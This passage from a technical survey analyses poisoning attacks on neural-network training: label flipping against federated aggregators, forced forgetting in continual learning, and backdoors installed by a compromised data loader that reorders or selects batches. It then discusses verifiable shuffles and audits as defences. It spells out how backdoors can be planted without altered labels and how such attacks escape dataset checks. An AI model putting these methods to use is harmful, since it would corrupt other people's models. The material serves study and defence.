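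*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that robust rules can even be worse than a plain average when workers have very different data. Suppose nine honest workers each hold one class, and for one entry of the gradient eight of them send 1 while the ninth sends −9. The honest average is −0.11. If a poisoned worker also sends 1, the average of all ten is 0, but the median is 1. The median ignores the ninth worker's value, even though only that worker has information about its class. If the honest workers instead had similar data and all sent −0.11, a poisoned value of 9 would move the average to 0.8 and leave the median at −0.11.

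Peng and colleagues use this to bound the error that remains after long training, measured by the squared gradient of the honest workers' loss. Let $\delta$ be the share of poisoned workers, $\xi$ the largest distance between an honest worker's gradient and the honest average, and $A$ the largest such distance for a poisoned worker. The error is at most of order $\delta^2A^2$ with plain averaging and $\rho^2\xi^2$ with a robust rule, where $\rho$ measures how closely the rule approximates the honest average. $A$ has no limit if poisoned workers can send arbitrary gradients, but it stays bounded under label flipping in softmax regression because the inputs limit the size of the gradient.

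Centred clipping limits how far each worker can pull the result, and FABA discards workers that look like outliers. When workers' data differ so much that $A$ and $\xi$ are of similar size, the bounds compare as follows, with constant factors left out of the ratios.

| Rule | Order of the remaining error | Ratio to the mean, 10% poisoned | Ratio to the mean, 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | 1 | 1 |
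| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| Centred clipping | $\delta\xi^2$ | 10 | 3.3 |
| FABA | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | 2.0 | 100 |

No method that treats all workers alike can guarantee an error of lower order than the mean's in this setting. But the entries for the other rules are upper bounds, so a larger entry does not prove a larger error. The constants also matter, since the full bound for the trimmed mean with nine honest workers contains another factor of 81.

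The experiments used ten workers, one of them poisoned. In one attack, the poisoned worker relabeled each of its examples at every step with the label to which the current model assigned the lowest probability. When each worker held a single class, plain averaging gave the best accuracy on a linear model, a two-layer network and a small convolutional network, although every aggregation rule gave lower accuracy than training without an attack. Part of that shortfall would have occurred even if the poisoned worker had left, because it held all the training images of one class and the model could not have learned that class without them.

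With similar data on every worker, the mean was noticeably worse than the robust rules on the linear model. On the two networks, nearly all the rules, including the mean, stayed close to the accuracy without an attack. A convolutional network trained by plain averaging therefore barely suffered when a per-round attacker mislabelled a tenth of the data. The greedy attack might do more damage, because this attacker used a cruder rule and could not choose which examples to mislabel. Still, this is the closest available test on a convolutional network, and it gives little reason to expect severe damage from the greedy attack.

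### How realistic the attacker is

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi call their attacker omniscient and say they chose this assumption to allow a comparison with gradient attacks. The attacker knows the current weights and the clean gradient of the whole batch, including the examples the attacker can't alter. The attacker can also give the same image different labels at different times.

Few real attackers have all of this. A participant in federated learning receives the shared model but not the other participants' gradients. They could estimate the clean gradient from their own data, much as the attacker in Bouaziz and colleagues does from a separate set. In central training, an attacker would need to read the weights and rewrite stored labels during the run. A victim who copies the labels at the start, or signs the label file as Dahme suggests, would block or expose the rewriting. In federated learning,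 the participant's labels stay on their own machine, so the server can't check them this way.

Large production systems are also harder to attack. Peng and colleagues cite a study of production federated learning by Shejwalkar and colleagues, in which fewer than 0.1% of the workers were poisoned and plain averaging still worked well. The greedy attack was tested against robust aggregation only with budgets of 5% or more.

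A larger gap is that El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi did not test their attack on a deep convolutional network or a transformer. In these networks, a score based only on the last layer misses most of the weights that a flip affects. The full score would correct for this with little extra computation, so the experiment is feasible.

### When the data arrive in stages

Some systems do receive their training data in rounds. In continual learning, a network learns a series of tasks and no longer has the data from earlier ones. Training on a new task tends to erase what the network learned before, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Continual-learning methods try to prevent this. Some restrict changes to weights that mattered for old tasks, and others train a generative model to imitate the old data and mix its output into later training.

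In *PACOL*, an attacker makes the network forget a chosen task. The network learns five tasks in order, and the attacker targets the first. While the network trains on the fourth and fifth, the attacker injects examples from the first task with randomly chosen wrong labels. The table gives accuracy on the first task after training on all five, for a network that replays generated data. The last column is for the paper's own attack, which keeps labels correct and alters the inputs of the current task so that their gradients resemble those of the flipped examples.

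| Data | No attack | 1% flips | 3% flips | 5% flips | 5% altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, a new rotation in each task | 93.3% | 49.6% | 22.4% | 16.5% | 83.4% |
| MNIST, two digits per task | 87.1% | 22.9% | 8.9% | 4.3% | 65.7% |
| SVHN house numbers, two digits per task | 71.0% | 35.5% | 20.1% | 14.7% | 59.8% |

An accuracy of 4.3% is below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten digits, so the network has learned wrong labels as well as forgotten the right ones. Accuracy on the last task hardly changed, so a user who tested only recent tasks would not notice the damage.

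The attacker here doesn't need to see the model or calculate anything, because the attack relies on the order of the data. In ordinary training, correctly labeled images counteract the flips on similar images throughout the run, but here the network no longer sees real examples from the first task by the time it reaches the fourth. The replayed imitations evidently don't counteract the flips strongly enough. If the network labels those imitations itself, as is common in this method, it may even give them the wrong labels once it has learned the flips.

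The effect was weaker in other experiments. On CIFAR-10 with two classes per task, flipping 1% of labels lowered accuracy on the first task from 78.3% to 76.9%, and flipping 3% lowered it to 71.9%. With elastic weight consolidation, a method that restricts weight changes, flipping 1% of labels on the rotated digits lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 60.8%, a drop within measurement error, but flipping 5% lowered it to 33.0%.

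These injected flips can be easy to find because images from an old task look out of place among those from a new one. On the rotated digits 0 and 1, a distance-based filter caught 58.6% of the flipped examples at the smallest budget tested and 98.5% at the largest. It caught 1.6% to 7.8% of the altered inputs. On CIFAR-10, the same filter caught at most 10.3% of the flips when it compared raw pixels and 57.6% when it compared features from a network.

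## Changing which examples enter each batch, and in what order

The *PACOL* results depended on when the flipped examples arrived. Shuffling determines this in ordinary training, but an attacker who controls the data loader can undo the shuffle and may then not need wrong labels.

Shumailov and colleagues tested three ways to manipulate batches. Reordering changes the sequence of the batches but not their contents. Reshuffling moves examples between batches, but each example still appears once per epoch. Replacing can repeat some examples and omit others.

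### Sorting the data by loss

The black-box attacker sees only the batches that pass through the loader. In the first epoch, the attacker passes them on unchanged, stores a copy of the data and trains a surrogate model on the same batches. In each later epoch, the attacker uses the surrogate to compute the loss of every example or batch, sorts them by loss and delivers them in the new order. The surrogate keeps training alongside the victim, so its losses roughly track the victim's.

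Shumailov and colleagues tried four orders: from low loss to high, from high to low, alternating between the two ends of the sorted list, and working outwards from its middle. An ideal attacker would use the curvature and gradient of every batch to calculate the most harmful order, but that takes too much computation. The loss is a rough substitute because examples with a high loss usually have large gradients.

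The surrogate can be much weaker than the victim. LeNet-5, a very small network, was good enough to attack a ResNet-18. A white-box attacker who used the victim's own losses did about as well as one who used the surrogate.

### Why sorted batches mislead training

To a first approximation, a step along the batch gradient $g$ changes the full loss $L$ by $-\eta\,\nabla L^\top g$. With random sampling, $g$ equals $\nabla L$ on average, so the average change is $-\eta\|\nabla L\|^2$ and the loss falls. If the attacker's choice of batch shifts the average of $g$ by a bias $b$, the change becomes

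$$-\eta\big(\|\nabla L\|^2+\nabla L^\top b\big).$$

When a batch's bias $b$ points against the full gradient and is longer than it, the loss rises. An attacker who uses every example once per epoch can't keep raising the loss this way if the weights barely move, because the batches' biases then cancel over the epoch. Large steps prevent this cancellation, which fits the finding of Shumailov and colleagues that the attacks need a sufficiently high learning rate.

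Reshuffling examples between batches gives the attacker more control over training than reordering the batches. The average of 32 randomly chosen examples varies only about 18% as much as a single example, so random batches are all fairly similar and their order matters little. If the attacker groups examples with similar losses into batches of 32, the batch averages keep most of the variation found between single examples.

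Shumailov and colleagues prove a related result for a model with one weight and small steps. Suppose the batch gradients are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the curvature lies between $m$ and $M$. Sorting then increases the order-dependent part of the update if

$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\ge\sqrt{\pi}\,\Big(\frac Mm-1\Big).$$

For $M=2m$, the ratio must be at least 1.8. A ratio of 5 for single examples falls to 0.9 for random batches of 32 but stays close to 5 for batches sorted by gradient. The proof does not show that a larger order-dependent part lowers accuracy.

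### Reordering against reshuffling

The table gives the loss of test accuracy in percentage points for batches of 32, as a range over the four orders. "Stored" means the attacker replays the data copied in the first epoch. "Fresh" means the attacker collects the data again every epoch, with new random crops and rotations.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | AG News, small text classifier |
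|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Reordering, stored | 10.9 to 12.3 | 21.5 to 24.1 | up to 0.5 |
| Reordering, fresh | 0.2 to 1.1 | 0.7 to 3.2 | up to 0.7 |
| Reshuffling, stored | 59.5 to 64.4 | 44.2 to 57.6 | 1.6 to 34.3 |
| Reshuffling, fresh | 55.3 to 80.0 | 13.2 to 19.0 | 2.4 to 41.2 |

Reordering has almost no effect when the data are fresh. Most of the damage in the "stored" row probably comes from showing the network identical crops and rotations every epoch, which encourages memorisation. Training accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 95.5% to over 99% in those runs, and the text classifier, which uses no crops or rotations, was unharmed. A run that replayed stored images in random order would settle the question, but Shumailov and colleagues do not report one. Fixed batches alone are unlikely to explain the loss, since the earlier network that repeated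 the same batches in the same order still reached 95.25%.

On CIFAR-10, reshuffling reduced the networks to near random guessing in almost every epoch after the first. The table understates the damage because it gives the accuracy of the network with the lowest test loss, which came from the first epoch, when the attacker was still collecting data. Shumailov and colleagues say the CIFAR-100 figures also come from the first epoch, but the stored-data networks there had training accuracies of 96% or more. A ResNet-50 is very unlikely to reach that in one epoch, so those figures probably come from a later one.

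The settings favoured the attacker to some extent. The CIFAR-10 victim used Adam with a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times the usual default. Each figure comes from a single run, and results typically vary between runs by 1 to 3 points for images and up to 15 points for text. The losses from fresh reordering are therefore within this variation, and even the larger text results are uncertain.

Changing the order of examples can also disrupt the training of convex models. When Shumailov and colleagues fitted a straight line to noisy data one example at a time, sorted by error, the two weights kept circling the best fit without reaching it. With batches of four, the weights converged.

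### After normal batches resume

In another experiment, the attacker interfered only during epoch 10 of a 100-epoch run on CIFAR-10. The most damaging version filled each batch with images of a single class, and the ResNet-18 lost much of what it had learned. Shumailov and colleagues report that the harm lasted more than 90 epochs, through the end of the run.

By epoch 100, however, the lasting drop in accuracy could be small. The reported drop for sorting the batches from low loss to high is 3%, which is no larger than the spread between ordinary runs. Repeated runs would be needed to show that it is permanent. A victim who notices the sudden drop at epoch 10 can also go back to a checkpoint saved before it, so this attack mainly wastes computing time.

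### A poisoned gradient made from genuine examples

An attacker in the data loader can also install a backdoor. The attacker begins with a batch $\hat X$ of images that contain the trigger and carry the target label. Instead of training the victim on it, the attacker looks for a batch $X_i$ of genuine, correctly labelled examples with nearly the same gradient:

$$\min_{X_i\subset X}\;\big\|\nabla_\theta L(\hat X;\theta_k)-\nabla_\theta L(X_i;\theta_k)\big\|.$$

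The update depends only on the gradient, so a batch whose gradient perfectly matched the poisoned batch's would move the weights in exactly the same way. Shumailov and colleagues call this attack batch-order backdooring when the attacker wants the model to respond to a trigger, and batch-order poisoning when the attacker wants it to make an error on one chosen input. FLIP also matches gradients, but it does so by changing labels before training. The batch-order attacker leaves the labels correct and selects examples based on the current weights of the victim model or a surrogate.

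Finding the best batch exactly is infeasible because CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images can form about $10^{115}$ batches of 32, and the best image to add depends on those already chosen. Shumailov and colleagues instead draw 300 random batches and keep the one whose gradient is closest to the target gradient. Up to 30% of the final batch is ordinary data.

Random search improves quickly at first and then slows down. If match quality is normally distributed, the best of 100 draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 300 is 2.9 and the best of 1,000 is 3.2. In a test with the flag-like trigger, the matching error fell to roughly three quarters of its starting value over 700 draws, with most of the drop in the first hundred. So the selected batches only loosely imitate the poisoned one, and the attack relies on several of them pushing the model's weights in a similar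 direction.

Shumailov and colleagues say that this attacker can introduce arbitrary behaviour if the covariance matrix of the gradients is non-singular, meaning the gradients vary in every direction. That condition can't hold for a large network at fixed weights. The gradients of 50,000 images span at most 50,000 directions, but a ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so some poisoned gradients must be impossible to match.

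The main experiment used a VGG-16 trained normally on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs. One trigger is a flag-like pattern over the whole picture, and the other is nine white lines at the top. Both cover 30% of the image. The table shows the percentage of triggered test images classified as the target class.

| Training data | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random batches | 10.9 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
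| Selected for white lines, black-box | 17.6 | 16.6 | 16.2 |
| Selected for white lines, white-box | 33.9 | 25.0 | 21.8 |
| Selected for flag, black-box | 56.3 | 48.8 | 68.1 |
| Selected for flag, white-box | 91.0 | 77.1 | 69.5 |
| Trigger added to training images | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.7 |

The results depend heavily on the trigger, and those for the flag trigger also vary between target classes, with a standard deviation of 13 to 23 points. The paper's introduction reports 91% for the white-box attack and 68% for the black-box attack, but these figures come from different batch sizes. At a batch size of 32, the black-box figure is 56%. Larger batches generally weakened the attack, probably because the gradients of random batches of 128 vary only half as much as those of batches of 32, which leaves the attacker less to choose from.

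Clean accuracy stayed between 78% and 83%, about the same as without an attack. Most models learned the backdoor within three to five of the attacker's batches. To change the prediction for one chosen image, the attacker needed three to five batches on ResNet-18 and VGG-11, about 10 on MobileNet and about 50 on VGG-16. This lowered accuracy by up to 10%.

These runs end with the attacker's batches, so they do not show whether the backdoor survives further normal training. FLIP's labels stay wrong for all 200 epochs, but here nothing reinforces the backdoor once the attacker stops choosing batches. Until someone measures how quickly the backdoor fades, it is safest to assume that the attacker needs control near the end of training.

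### Mole Recruitment

A simpler attack uses the last few batches to make the network confuse two classes. Wisdom, Gokhale and colleagues (2023), in *Mole Recruitment*, define "moles" as genuine images of one class that a classifier rates as most similar to another. To attack the class "car", for example, the attacker collects the truck images that the trained network rates most likely to be cars. Further training on these images, correctly labelled as trucks, makes the network associate car-like features with the label "truck".

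The attacker takes 100 moles and adds 100 random images from each of the other classes, so every class is equally common. For CIFAR-10 this makes 1,000 images, or two updates at the batch size of 512 used for the ResNets. Wisdom and colleagues tried the attack on every pair of classes, using an already trained network.

Most pairs had little effect. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the attacked class lost 2.7 points on average, but dogs lost 51.6 points when the moles were cats, and cars lost 50.4 when the moles were trucks. When the moles were cars, trucks lost only 21.2 points. The network took the same number of extra steps on equally balanced data for the many harmless pairs, so the moles themselves must have caused the large drops.

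Damage peaked at a few hundred moles, because a larger set has to include images that are less confusing. Combining four pairs in one attack lowered overall accuracy by 14 points, mostly by reducing accuracy on dogs and cars. A vision transformer also lost accuracy on the attacked classes, but it lost some on all the other classes too, so part of the drop on the attacked classes came from the extra training.

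Wisdom and colleagues note that a victim can avoid the attack by shuffling the training data, so they propose continual learning as the realistic setting. In that setting, they picked moles with CLIP, a public model that compares images with text, so the attacker needed no access to the victim. After the second task and each later one, the network trained for one extra epoch on the selected images.

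The main result is a 48.6% relative fall in accuracy on the attacked classes of CIFAR-100, but the method's average accuracy was only 21.2% before the attack. DER, a stronger method, had an accuracy of 72.0% on 100 ImageNet classes before the attack, and its accuracy on the attacked classes fell by about 21% in relative terms, with little variation over five trials.

The baseline in these tests had no extra epoch, which makes the effect of the moles harder to isolate. With a method called SSRE on CIFAR-100, the attacked classes lost about 7% of their accuracy, while the average over all classes fell by 18%. Moles should hurt the attacked classes most, so the extra epoch seems to have caused much of the drop. A better baseline would include an extra epoch on randomly chosen images.

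### The access this takes

A dishonest annotator only has to submit wrong labels once, whereas the batch attacker must run code inside the victim's training system at the right time, with enough computing power to train a surrogate or compare hundreds of gradients for each batch. But the batch attack leaves no evidence in the dataset. Because every label is correct, the neighbour and class-average audits that catch FLIP's labels would not detect it.

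Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023), in *Dropout Attacks*, discuss who might have this kind of access: someone who slips malicious code into a machine-learning library, a rogue employee at a cloud company, or the company itself. Their own attack corrupts dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen units during training. The attacker always switches off the units for images of one class, which in effect removes that class from the data. The network then recognised at most 0.5% of the test images in that class. The result resembles that of a replacement attack, although the loader delivers every image correctly.

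Anyone with enough control to choose or order the batches could also change labels or edit the finished model. Yuan and colleagues argue that tampering with random choices is harder to detect and easier to deny, since any particular choice could have happened by chance. This argument is more convincing for a few selected batches than for whole epochs of sorted ones. A random batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images contains about 13 from each class, give or take 3, so a batch of 128 cats could not plausibly occur by chance.

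### Making the shuffle verifiable

Checking the dataset before training does not help much against reordering. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) describes comparing hashes, short fingerprints of the data, for the whole set or for separate chunks. This would expose changed labels but not a reordered epoch, which contains exactly the same examples.

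The defender also has to fix the order in advance. A pseudorandom generator turns a short seed into a complete shuffle, so anyone who knows the seed and the dataset can work out which examples belong in each batch. Several systems for proving how someone trained a model already do this:

- *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) takes the seed from the previous block of a blockchain, so the trainer can't know the order beforehand.
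- *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) draws both the starting weights and the batches from shared randomness, and rounds intermediate results so that different hardware can reproduce them.
- *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) publishes a fingerprint of the dataset and, in its public mode, a seed that fully determines the sampling.

The attacker must not control the seed. An attacker who could replay the training with many seeds might not find one that ruins overall accuracy. But given how much the predictions for a single image varied across Jordan's runs, the attacker might need to try only a few seeds to find one that makes the model misclassify a chosen input.

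A log of the image indices in each batch takes only about 40 megabytes for 200 epochs of CIFAR-10 training, whereas Yuan and colleagues consider it too resource-intensive to record every unit that dropout switches off. But a compromised loader could log the correct indices and deliver different images, so the check has to fingerprint the batch as it enters the model, using code the attacker can't alter.

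An auditor can also check the logged order of the training data against the model's saved weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, found that language models briefly overfit data they have just trained on. The loss on a segment of training data, relative to validation loss, is usually lowest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on that segment. If the log gives a false order, this dip appears at a different checkpoint from the one the log implies. The auditor can also retrain from one checkpoint to the next and check whether the resulting weights match the saved ones.

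Choi and colleagues report that their methods caught a wide variety of forged training records on two language models, using as little as 1.3% of the original computation. They acknowledge that a check that uses little computation will almost certainly miss changes to a few data points. This is a serious limit for detecting changes to batches, because an attack on five batches of 32 would affect only 0.03% of the updates in ten epochs on CIFAR-10. An auditor who retrains a random 5% of the segments between checkpoints has a 5% chance of catching an attack confined to one segment, but a 99% chance if it affects a hundred. *Training Witnesses* (2026) also relies on committing to a record and then checking random parts of it.

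These systems mostly address a trainer who lies to an outsider, while Shumailov and colleagues consider an honest trainer whose data loader has been corrupted. Tests against forged records do not show how well the same checks would catch sorted or gradient-matched batches, and no well-known study has measured it.

### Combining batch control with label flips

Shumailov and colleagues keep every label correct, and El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's greedy attacker changes labels without choosing the batches. No well-known attack does both, changing labels and choosing the batches, although less prominent work may have done so.

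Controlling the batches could make a small set of fixed flips more harmful. An attacker might hold back the correctly labelled images most similar to the flipped ones, or deliver the flips last, when no later training will correct them. The *PACOL* results suggest that late flips can be very damaging. Packing all the flips into a few batches might work less well, as it did for the backdoors of Souly and colleagues. A simple first experiment would use the same 1,500 flips in three training runs, spreading them evenly in the first, delivering them late in the second and packing them together in the third. It would compare the results with a run that delivers correctly labelled images late.
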